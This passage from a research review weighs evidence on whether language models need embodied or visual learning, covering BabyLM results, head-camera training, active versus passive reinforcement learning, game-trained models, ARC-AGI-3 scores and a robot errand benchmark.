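*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) extended the comparison to a system that controls movement. In the simulated world BabyAI, a simple agent moves around a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys, following instructions such as "go to the red ball" or "escape from the blue box". The agent began without knowing what any word meant and learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations from a program that can carry out every instruction.

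The vocabulary combined six action phrases, three objects and six colours into 108 possible instructions. Milano and Nolfi found the 15 nearest neighbours of each instruction in the agent and in several language models. The agent shared 68% to 70% of these neighbours with three large language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek), compared with 13% for random lists of numbers. The language models shared 83% to 93% with one another.

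Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared representations. But much of the agreement could be very coarse. If the agent and a language model agreed only on a group of 21 likely neighbours for each instruction, and each picked from that group at random, some of their picks would still match. The table compares the overlap this would produce with the overlap Milano and Nolfi measured for Llama.

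| Neighbours counted | Expected from random picks within a shared group of 21 | Measured for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 48% | 47% |
| 15 | 71% | 70% |

The match is close, but each instruction shares its action phrase with 17 others, so two systems that did little more than group instructions by action would produce much of this match. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for images, with agreement on broad groups but little on the order within them.

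The agent is also a doubtful example of embodied learning, because it learned from recordings of another program's actions. Like the kitten in the basket, it had no control over what it saw during training.

Even a perfect overlap would not show that a language model can act. A model can represent "pick up the key" and "pick up the ball" similarly without being able to find either object. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that their measures do not directly test "functional equivalence or causal grounding". A cheap experiment could test both. One agent would start with Llama's representations of the 108 instructions, and another with the same representations assigned to the wrong instructions. If the first agent needed far fewer demonstrations to reach the same success rate, the structure learned from text would be useful for action.

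## Small models trained from scratch with and without sight

If images teach a language model anything that text does not, the benefit should be largest when the model has been trained on very little text. Trillions of words of training text will mention many times that bananas are yellow, so a photograph of one adds almost nothing, but the fact may never appear in the number of words a child hears. Researchers can test this by training small models from scratch, some with images and some without, which ensures that the text-only models have had no exposure to images.

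Such experiments cost very little. One text-only model from the competition described below has about 120 million parameters and is trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes about 1.2 × 10^18 calculations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would finish in just over three hours, which costs less than $10 at $2 an hour.

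### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. *Looking to Learn* (Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that children learn their first language from tens of millions of words, while leading models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The organisers supply a collection of conversations, speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

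Most of the tests present two sentences and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the better one, so guessing scores 50%. In BLiMP, one of the two sentences is ungrammatical. EWoK tests everyday knowledge of the physical and social world, and COMPS tests knowledge of what things are like.

The 2023 BabyLM competition had a "loose" track in which entrants could add data other than language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that models in this track tended to score lower than those trained on only 10 million words of text. In 2024 the organisers added a multimodal track and supplied 100 million words for it, half ordinary text and half captions for about 2.9 million images. None of the three teams that entered beat the two baseline models the organisers had trained. The better of these baselines averaged about 65% on the text-only tests, practically the same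 as the best text-only baseline (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024)).

Only one multimodal model entered the BabyLM Challenge in 2025. The table shows its scores and those of the baselines, taken from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Trained on images? | Language tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (best version) | No | 63.0 | – |
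| GPT-2 | No | 55.4 | – |
| Flamingo | Yes | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| GIT | Yes | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| BitMar (the entry) | Yes | 49.0 | 26.7 |

Flamingo and GIT did about as well on language as GPT-2, the simplest text-only baseline. All three read about a billion words, counting repeats, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although their designs differ. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 shows that a better design for learning from text helped far more than adding images did.

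The BabyLM organisers dropped the multimodal track in 2026 because it had too few entries and none had beaten the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants in the text tracks may still use images, but their models are tested only on language.

Four teams in two years are too few to show that images cannot help. A study from the 2024 competition is better evidence because it varied the visual data within one design. According to Ganescu and colleagues, Klerings and colleagues found that training GIT on images improved its answers about images but did not change its scores on text-only tests.

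### Learning from a child's head camera

Captioned photographs differ greatly from a child's experience, so some researchers use video from cameras worn on children's heads, paired with what adults said at the time.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a single child, about 1.5% of a year's waking hours. They used contrastive training, which turns each picture and utterance into a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until those that belong together are similar. The model learned to connect words with objects, which shows that a learner can pick up some word meanings from very little real experience, without built-in knowledge of language. But the result does not show that sight improves a model's language, because a text-only model cannot take a test of matching words to pictures.

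In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to three children, who wore cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. From 478 hours of recordings, the researchers kept the 138 hours in which the speech fitted the picture reasonably well. They trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained it further on 113,000 question-and-answer examples. They adapted their tests from a standard set that psychologists use with young children.

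| Task | Guessing | Baby model | GPT-4o | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 31.8% | 63.9% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Matching an object among similar ones | 33.3% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Counting up to 12 objects | 8.3% | 47.3% | 39.0% | 99.1% |
| Choosing the natural image with more objects | 50.0% | 60.5% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Choosing the picture that fits a word | 25.0% | 32.4% | 93.7% | 91.8% |

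A model trained on 138 hours of video can count better than GPT-4o, but this may be mostly because of its extra training, which included examples of nearly all the tasks in the test. On two tasks that the examples left out, the model did little better than guessing, although one closely resembled counting and the other resembled the picture vocabulary task. The overall score is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues report 63.9% in their main table and 55.2% elsewhere. The model's weak vocabulary is more relevant here, because watching a child's life should teach it to connect words to things.

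Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, looked for the reason such models learn so few words. They compared four collections of similar size, using the same training methods on each:

- BabyView, 863 hours of head-camera video from young children
- Ego4D, video from cameras worn by adults
- HowTo, a set of instructional videos
- COCO-MC, photographs with captions

An existing image–text model scored the real pairs of words and pictures in each collection, then the same words and pictures paired at random, to measure how well the words fitted the pictures. The result is 0 if the two sets of scores were indistinguishable and 1 if they did not overlap.

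Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each collection. CLIP+ learns mainly by contrastive training, while LLaVA learns to write captions. The test had about 3,700 questions on matching words and sentences to pictures and used only words from each model's own training data.

| Training data | Fit of words to pictures | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
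| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| HowTo | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models learned almost nothing from head-camera video. Parents often talk about things the child is not looking at, or about past or future events.

To test whether poor matches between words and images were to blame, the researchers gave varying shares of the COCO-MC pictures the wrong captions. With all the captions wrong, CLIP+ fell to chance. With three-quarters wrong, it still scored 61.2%, well above its score with BabyView. Mismatched words therefore harm learning, but other differences may have contributed to the failure on head-camera video. For example, the average utterance in BabyView is five words long, half the length of a COCO-MC caption.

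The results do not contradict each other, even though BabyView has about 14 times as many hours of video as Vong's group used. Vong's group tested its model on images from the same source as its training data, which is easier than recognising things in unfamiliar pictures. Lin and colleagues also tested grammar and adjectives. Still, their result makes it harder to argue that present methods could learn language as a child does if given a child's view of the world.

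They also tested whether learning to connect words with pictures improved the language part of each model. The language part of CLIP+ scored 72.4% on text-only tests before this training on BabyView and 71.4% afterwards. With captioned photographs, its score went from 76.2% to 76.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The language part of LLaVA got worse whichever collection was used.

### Starting with pictures of words

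Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2024 that visual grounding helps models learn word meanings when they have little data. Their method links images to individual words as well as whole captions. Ganescu and colleagues tried it in a BabyLM model and found that it lowered four of the five scores they measured. The grammar score fell from 74.3% to 70.3%, and the score for answering questions about images fell from 50.0% to 36.6%. They suggest that the method's results depend on the image format, the training data and how many examples the model processes at once. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* adds that the gains Zhuang's group found can fade with more training, as one would expect if images mainly help models trained on little text.

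Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, used images in a different way. The lists of numbers that stand for tokens in a language model normally start out random. Bylinina based many of the starting lists on pictures:

1. Take 563,000 labelled regions of images, such as the part of a photograph that shows a banana.
2. Turn each region into 768 numbers with an image model that has never received any text.
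3. Average the numbers for all the regions with the same label, and use the result as that word's starting list.
4. Train the model on about 10 million words of text, with no more images.

The method is named after St Augustine, who wrote that he learned words as a child when his elders pointed at things and named them. The models with and without pictures were trained on the same text, unlike the BabyLM baselines.

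Bylinina tried three image models and three vocabulary sizes. All nine combinations beat their text-only baselines on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things, by 1.3 points on average. Grammar and general world knowledge did not improve consistently. The nine models shared only three baselines, so one that scored low by chance could have inflated several of the gains. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because Bylinina also repeated one comparison with three random seeds and found gains of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 points.

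A more specific test had 7,416 items about colour, material, size and shape. A typical item checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". At the end of training, the models that had started with pictures scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher. They gained most on colour. Colour was also where people born blind differed most from sighted people in their knowledge of animals.

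It is less clear that the words with pictures were responsible for the gain. Common words were much more likely to have pictures, and models learn more about common words anyway. After Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, pairs of nouns with pictures gained 1.2 points and other pairs gained 1.0. Bylinina then generated pictures for 1,155 words that had none, but scores did not improve further. This was a poor test, because each generated scene contained about six of the words and their starting lists of numbers were nearly identical. A useful control would be to give each word the list made from another word's pictures. If the gain remained, it would have come from better-organised starting numbers, not from sight.

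The order of training may also matter. Bylinina's models received visual information before they read anything, and they improved. Lin and colleagues trained the language part on text first, connected it to pictures afterwards, and found no benefit on a similar test of visual properties. These results fit Pezzulo and colleagues' view that experience should come before language, although the two studies also used different models, text and test questions.

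### Predicting the result of an action

A photograph can show what a banana looks like, but to learn what slicing is, a learner needs to see the banana before and after. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets containing an image, a sentence describing an action, and an image of the result. They used about 351,000 sets from real videos and another 489,000 in which an AI image generator had produced the second image.

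Each model practised some mixture of three tasks:

- **Naming the action:** given both images, predict the sentence.
- **Predicting forwards:** given the first image and the sentence, predict the second image.
- **Predicting backwards:** given the second image and the sentence, predict the first.

The researchers then measured, in bits of surprise, how well each model predicted the words of a sentence when given both images. One bit less means the model assigned the correct word twice the probability. The table shows the results for verbs in new verb-noun combinations, using the generated images.

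| Share of practice spent naming, predicting forwards and predicting backwards | Surprise at the correct verb |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 8.53 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 8.41 bits |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 8.15 bits |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 8.05 bits |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 8.61 bits |

The best mixture raised the typical probability of the correct verb from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265. Models that spent half of their practice predicting backwards also learned verbs faster, making half of their eventual progress on them after about 340 training steps, compared with 500 for models that only named actions. Noun learning sped up much less, from about 490 steps to 440 at best.

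Ma and colleagues expected the largest benefit for verbs such as "open" and "slice", which describe a result, because two still images show less about verbs such as "lick", which describe a manner of acting. With the prediction tasks, the models learned result verbs faster, and manner verbs at almost the same speed as before. The final scores fit the theory less well. In the real videos, the best mixture reduced surprise by 0.28 bits for result verbs and 0.15 bits for manner verbs, but it helped the nouns in those sentences about as much as the verbs.

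A control experiment supports the idea that the link between action and result mattered. The researchers trained more models after swapping the action sentences in the prediction tasks, so that a picture of a sliced banana might go with a sentence about peeling it. These models received the same images, but their choice of words depended less on the particular result in the image.

The benefit disappeared when only a third of the practice involved naming actions, so predicting images helped only if the model also got enough practice with language. This complicates the idea that perception matters most when language is scarce, because a learner may need a certain amount of language before it can use what it sees.

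The study compares ways of learning from images, and all its models saw them. Their image-processing component had also already been trained on other images, so we cannot tell from the results whether a text-only model would have needed images to understand "slice". The study does support LeCun's view that predicting the effects of actions is a useful way to learn, at least for verbs.

### Why the gains are small or absent

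Bylinina's results count against the simplest explanation, that a language model can't learn anything from images, because a small amount of visual information improved knowledge of objects in every comparison. But the improvement was only one to three points. The GPT-2 baseline in the 2025 competition scored about six points higher on language tests when trained on 100 million words than on 10 million. The tests are different, so this gives only a rough sense of scale.

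Another possibility is that images help but captions are poor material for learning language. Captions are short and repetitive, and in the multimodal track they replaced half of the conversations and stories. The Flamingo and GIT baselines also trained on the captions four times as often as on the other text, so captions made up 80% of the words in their training. Yet both models matched GPT-2, which trained on no captions. Either the images made up for worse text, or captions are not much worse for these tests. Training the same model on the captions without the images would show which.

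The clearest sign of harm is in grammar. In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) found that their multimodal models did worse than text-only ones on grammar tests. Averaging the parameters of the two kinds of model reduced the problem.

The method of combining images with text may also be part of the problem. BabyLM supplied each image as a single list of numbers, which loses much of the information about where things are in it. Ganescu and colleagues added several mechanisms to compensate, including one that adjusts how much the model relies on the image for each word. None fully solved the problem, and a version without that mechanism did about as well. Lin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the method matters. When three-quarters of the captions were wrong, CLIP+ still scored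 61.2%, while LLaVA scored 50.9%, barely above chance. A better method might therefore learn much more from the same head-camera video.

Finally, the standard tests may measure the wrong things. Seeing a banana should not help anyone decide whether "the bananas is ripe" is grammatical. EWoK is more suitable in principle, but it is too hard for small models. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), four text-only models trained on 100 million words scored between 51.7% and 55.4% on it, where guessing would score 50%. When scores are this close to chance, images could teach a model something useful without changing its score.

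This last explanation has the best support, because Bylinina found no consistent gain on the usual tests of grammar and world knowledge but a repeatable one on questions about objects. It cannot be the only one, since Lin and colleagues also tested visual properties and found no gain. The method, and perhaps the order of training, must matter too. The evidence so far favours a weak form of the efficiency claim, in which sight makes a few kinds of word easier to learn, but gives little support to the claim that a language learner needs sight.

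### Learners that only watch

Nearly all these models receive images but do not act, so they test the effect of sight much more than the effect of having a body. The children who wore the cameras chose where to look and what to pick up. A model trained on the recordings is passive, like the kitten in the basket, and is not even given information about which changes in the picture came from the child's own movements. Ma and colleagues' models predict the results of actions but do not choose which actions to take.

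BabyLM's 2025 interaction track came closest to learning by acting. A small model could write text and get corrections or scores from a larger one. The winning model wrote story endings, which the larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in this track beat the models in the main text-only track. This is weak evidence about embodied learning, because the small model could act only by writing.

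Head-camera data could support a slightly better test. Wang and colleagues note that the BabyView cameras also contain motion sensors, so an experimenter could train one model on the video alone and another on the video plus the child's head movements, then compare how many words each learns. If the second model learned more words, information about the body's movements would help with language even when the learner can't control them. Testing the value of control requires a learner that can move, and the section "Four affordable experiments, their costs and what each result would mean" includes a matched-budget design with such a learner.

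## Acting, watching and reading in simulated worlds

Researchers can repeat Held and Hein's kitten experiment in software with much better controls. They also use simulated worlds to test whether practice at taking actions improves reasoning about other things, and whether models that learned mainly from text can handle an unfamiliar world.

### A kitten carousel for software

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their experiment directly on the kitten carousel. They trained pairs of programs on 57 Atari video games:

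1. The active program played the game. It learned to estimate how many points each possible move would eventually bring, and usually made the move with the highest estimate.
2. The passive program had the same design but different random starting numbers. It received the active program's screens, moves and scores in the same order, and learned from them in the same way.
3. Each program then played alone.

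The passive programs generally played much worse than their partners, even though both learned from the same data. They did so despite an advantage over the kitten in the basket, which, as *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out, had no access to the other kitten's motor commands.

An active program that overrates a move can correct its mistake, because it makes the move, loses points and lowers its estimate. A passive program may overrate a move that its partner hardly ever makes, and nothing in its data will correct the error. When it later plays alone, it makes the bad move and ends up in situations the data never covered. On average, the two programs in a pair rated different moves highest in more than three-quarters of situations.

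Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained program and let the copy keep learning from the original's play. The copy started out as good as the original but soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

The gap shrank considerably when 10% to 20% of a passive program's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. It also shrank, and in some games closed, when the passive program learned to copy its partner's estimates for every possible move, including those the partner had not made. The passive program needed information about untried moves, and it could get this from its partner's estimates without acting while it learned.

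Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, ran similar comparisons on 31 tasks, most of them with simulated robots. Their programs learned a world model and then practised inside it. The passive programs again tended to do worse, because they learned moves that worked only in their own inaccurate model. Training them only on the later, more expert part of the active program's experience made the problem worse, because a skilled program rarely gets into situations where things go wrong.

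Recordings of exploration were much more useful. When the active program had sought out the parts of the world it could not yet predict, the passive program generally did better than the active one. On hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, pure exploration produced too little relevant experience, and a mixture of exploring and pursuing the task worked better. Passive programs could also catch up by collecting some experience of their own. If they did this only when their predictions were poor, they needed on average about 6% as much experience as the active programs had collected.

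The 2,000 runs took 20,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about $20 a run at $2 an hour.

These experiments support a modest version of the efficiency claim, since a passive learner depends on someone else having explored. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* makes the same point about robotics, where many developers collect data by having people steer robots remotely. It argues that robots will learn inefficiently unless they can try actions themselves. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a little such practice may help a lot. But all these tasks involved controlling a body or playing a game, so we can't infer much from them about reasoning in general.

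### What a moving viewpoint adds

Moving also changes what a learner sees, which may help whether or not it controls the movement. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained programs to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". Each program practised lifting ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then tested whether it could put the other seven there.

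| What the program saw | Success with the other seven objects |
|---|---|
| A flat grid, seen whole from above | 40% |
| A flat grid, seen through a small window centred on the program | 60% |
| A three-dimensional room, seen in first person | 63% |

All three kinds of program acted, so the differences came from the worlds and the viewpoints. Most of the three-dimensional room's advantage came from centring the view on the program. Hill and colleagues suggest that centring the view makes perception easier because the program is always in the same place in its own view.

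They also compared acting with looking at a still image. Two learners with nearly identical networks received instructions such as "find a red ball". One walked up to the object, while the other saw a single image and answered "left" or "right". On new combinations of colour and shape, the learner that walked got 100% right and the one that saw an image got 80%.

The extra 20 points may not all come from acting, because the learner that walked also saw many more images, often from closer up. Hill and colleagues compare the benefit to data augmentation, in which developers train an image model on several altered copies of each picture. The experiment did not include a passive learner that received the walking learner's video, so it can't show how much of the difference came from acting.

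Training with a wider variety of objects also helped a lot. Hill and colleagues taught programs to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box". Programs trained on these instructions with six objects got only 40% right on new objects, worse than guessing, while those trained with 100 objects got 78%.

A more recent study, *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026), separates the effect of copying from that of acting. Its model, Act3D, starts with one view of a three-dimensional scene and explores to find the evidence it needs to answer a question. Its average score on six tests was about 31% before it learned to explore, 48.6% after it copied recorded explorations, and 53.2% after it also learned by trial and error. Copying produced about 17 of the 22 points gained. This split may understate the value of acting, because copying came first and left less to learn. Ross3D,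 a model that does not explore, scored 50.7%.

*Thinking in 360°* (2025) found that a model searching for something could do better by turning a virtual camera than by examining the whole panorama at once. However, flattening a panorama distorts it, and models see few flattened panoramas in training, so some of the benefit may have come from the camera views' more familiar format.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

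*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learner that has only studied recordings can later run its own experiments. Each round had five variables, A to E, with a new set of hidden causal links between them. In each of five trials, the learner could raise or lower one variable and see what happened to the others. It then had to raise a particular variable as much as possible.

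During training, the learner only copied recordings of an expert program, which pushed each variable in turn and then used what it had found. In these recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the best way to raise E was to push D or something that acted through D. The learner still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched several simpler rules. It must have discovered D's effect on E through its own trials.

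Learners did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues let them watch the variables change naturally during the test but not intervene, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. The learners also needed varied recordings to train on. The original training set covered 1,277 patterns of causal links. When the researchers cut this to 428, learners did worse on new patterns, and at 195 they did badly.

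The researchers then gave a similar problem to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether the game rewarded objects with a unique colour, shape or texture. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these features. The model could apply the strategy to the third only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

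These passive learners succeeded where the Atari ones had failed, probably in part because the expert had tried every variable, including the useless ones, whereas a good Atari player rarely makes a move it rates as bad. Lampinen's learners also copied actions instead of estimating each action's value. Both differences favour learning from text, which includes accounts of failures as well as successes.

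The results suggest that a learner doesn't have to practise acting before it can investigate a new situation. However, they come from very small worlds, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models that have also practised acting to learn more robust strategies.

### From simulated worlds to other kinds of reasoning

Practice improves performance on similar tasks, as both camps would expect. *EmboMatrix* (Lei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write plans for household robots, using a simulator to carry out and score the plans. The trained model beat DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, by an average of 9.5 percentage points on two tests of such planning. To save time, the simulator skipped much of the physics and inserted ready-made outcomes, so the model mainly learned which steps achieve a goal and in what order.

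The harder test is whether this practice helps with tasks that look nothing like it. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini, Google's family of language-first models, to play video games. The model receives images of the screen and produces keyboard and mouse commands. It learned first mainly by copying human players, then by trial and error on tasks that software could check.

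SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. Much of the improvement seems to have come from Gemini. SIMA 1 had learned its vocabulary only from descriptions of play. SIMA 2's game training was in English, but it could follow instructions in French or German, or an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji.

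Knowledge from text therefore carried over to acting, but there is no sign that practice at acting improved reasoning. The SIMA Team compared the Gemini model's scores on three written tests before and after game training.

| Test | Change after copying players | Change after trial and error as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

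These are relative changes, so a model that had scored 80% in mathematics would have dropped to about 68%. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, which seems to understate them. The model kept its general abilities, but they were noticeably weaker, even though the researchers had mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the game data to protect them. This does not show that acting harms reasoning, because extra training on almost any narrow task can make a model forget other things, and the comparison did not include a model given the same amount of extra training on something else.

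### Snake and mathematics

Other researchers have found that games do improve reasoning. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM with 7 billion parameters on Snake, in which a growing snake must reach apples without hitting anything, and on a puzzle about rotated objects. After training on both games, the model's average score on three mathematics tests with images rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. The same VLM trained on mathematics problems instead scored 50.1%.

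The control experiments, which used only Snake, are more informative than this headline result.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Arithmetic about pictured objects | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Full method | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Without written hints on how to reason | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| With the board described only in words | 48.5% | 80.1% | 50.3% |
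| With random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Copying the correct answers | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |

Random rewards produced almost no improvement, so the model must have learned something from the correct ones. But most of the small gain in mathematics disappeared without the hints. Another language model had written these hints, which included advice such as calculating distances on the grid. Pictures of the board added little to a description in words. The largest gain was in arithmetic about pictured objects, but it was not specific to games, because the model trained on mathematics problems reached 79.3% on the same tests.

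The model also trained on positions recorded from games that another program had played. It named the best and worst moves in each position and received a reward if it was right, but its answer did not determine what it saw next. This is reinforcement learning without embodied learning, closer to solving chess problems than to playing chess.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, in which the model's moves changed the game. The researchers used simple games that show the world as a grid of text symbols. They trained three copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same method: one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then answered 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection.

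| Training | Reasoning problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming problems | 59.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games came first, but only by 1.2 points over the one trained on mathematics (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). The interval accounts for chance in the selection of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Some of the test problems were games, which may have favoured the model trained on them. On separate tests of advanced mathematics and software engineering, the changes were inconclusive.

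Gains may be small partly because a player rewarded only for winning learns tricks that work in a single game. *Stratagem* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that appears general and adaptable. It reports substantial gains on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and programming, especially on competition mathematics. But the extra reward encourages abstract reasoning directly, so the games may explain only part of these gains.

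Together, these studies show that interactive practice can help train reasoning, perhaps as much as mathematics problems do, but not that it teaches anything written problems cannot. All the models had also learned from a great deal of text before playing any games, so even a large gain would be consistent with learning from language first and adding practice later.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which creates tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new things, released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games with coloured shapes on a grid. The player receives no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so facts learned from text should give little direct help.

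The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works scores very low.

Scores rose quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

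Eight months after the March scores, models that still began with text could learn most of these games nearly as efficiently as people, without needing a robot. The March scores therefore did not prove that language-first models cannot learn an unfamiliar interactive world.

The cause of the rise is much harder to identify. Astra gained 30 points from a change of setup alone, so a low score can partly reflect how a tester connects a model to a game. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found a similar effect in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with the game's original text descriptions, 3.7% with images and 11.4% with a grid of symbols. Some of the failures that people blamed on a lack of embodied experience may therefore have been caused by how the game was presented to the model.

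The models also improved. In Craftax, Sol averaged 15.8% with its best setup, while GPT-6 Astra scored 51.4% with the same setup, though in only one game. Developers had been using reinforcement learning to train their models in software environments, including on programming tasks. Once ARC-AGI-3 was public, they could also build practice games like those in the benchmark. They have not published enough about this training for outsiders to tell how much it helped, compared with larger models or better text.

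The SIMA Team's results suggest that practice at acting matters. Without game training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the team's tasks, even though the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. The team concluded that pretraining on language and images does not by itself produce competent action. This is good evidence that text alone was not enough for that skill in 2025 models, but SIMA 2 shows that developers can add the skill after pretraining.

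An ARC-AGI-3 game waits for the player's next move, whereas SIMA 2 had to chase deer and fight in real time. Combat remained one of its weaknesses. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore little evidence of skill at fast or delicate movement. The next section, "General-purpose language models controlling cheap robots", covers tests of physical control, including some with simulated humanoids.

### Does acting in software count as embodied learning?

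How strongly the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against the necessity claim depends on the definition of embodied learning. The SIMA Team defines embodiment as the ability to perceive an environment, take actions that change it and learn from the consequences. That definition includes a model that learns by fixing programs, but Ma and Narayanan's narrower one excludes both that model and SIMA 2.

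This report's definition of embodied learning includes simulated worlds, so SIMA 2's trial-and-error training clearly qualifies. The grid games in *GlyphBench* probably do too, although the model receives symbols instead of sights and sounds. Xie and colleagues' version of Snake does not qualify, because the model's answers did not affect the game. Programming is a borderline case.

If embodied learning is defined broadly enough to include running a program, the claim that general intelligence needs it is easier to defend but much less interesting. Most leading models have already had some embodied learning in this sense, and language-first developers can accept the claim without building robots. Under a narrow definition, which requires a body in physical space, evidence can count against the claim. Someone who held this version should have considered a score of 79% on unfamiliar interactive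 games unlikely, so the result ought to reduce their confidence. It shouldn't surprise someone who thought only that a learner must interact with something.

Researchers can avoid much of this argument by testing the factors separately. Ostrovski and colleagues varied who chose the actions while keeping the data the same, and Hill and colleagues varied the viewpoint while every learner acted. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which copies of one text-trained model get equal amounts of practice, each at either written problems, programming or moving through a simulated space, and are then tested on new games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If programming helped as much as moving through the simulated space, the useful factor would be feedback on one's own actions, and a body would be just one way to get it.

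## General-purpose language models controlling cheap robots

Between October 2025 and December 2026, researchers connected commercial language models to small wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and mechanical arms, one of which sells for about $150. The models can take in pictures as well as text, and they had learned mainly from these two kinds of data, so the tests give some idea of how much physical ability such training provides.

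### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could run an errand indoors with a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot has no arms, so a person has to take the butter from its tray. The model chose one action at a time, such as driving a short distance, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message. The robot's own software steered and avoided obstacles.

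Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people also did the tasks, using the same tools through a web page. They did not know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag that probably contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
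| Notice that the user has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Do the whole errand | 27% | 40% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while the people averaged 95%. The models' two worst tasks had little to do with physical skill. In one run, the robot controlled by Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later. Chatbots normally stop after replying, so a clearer instruction might fix this.

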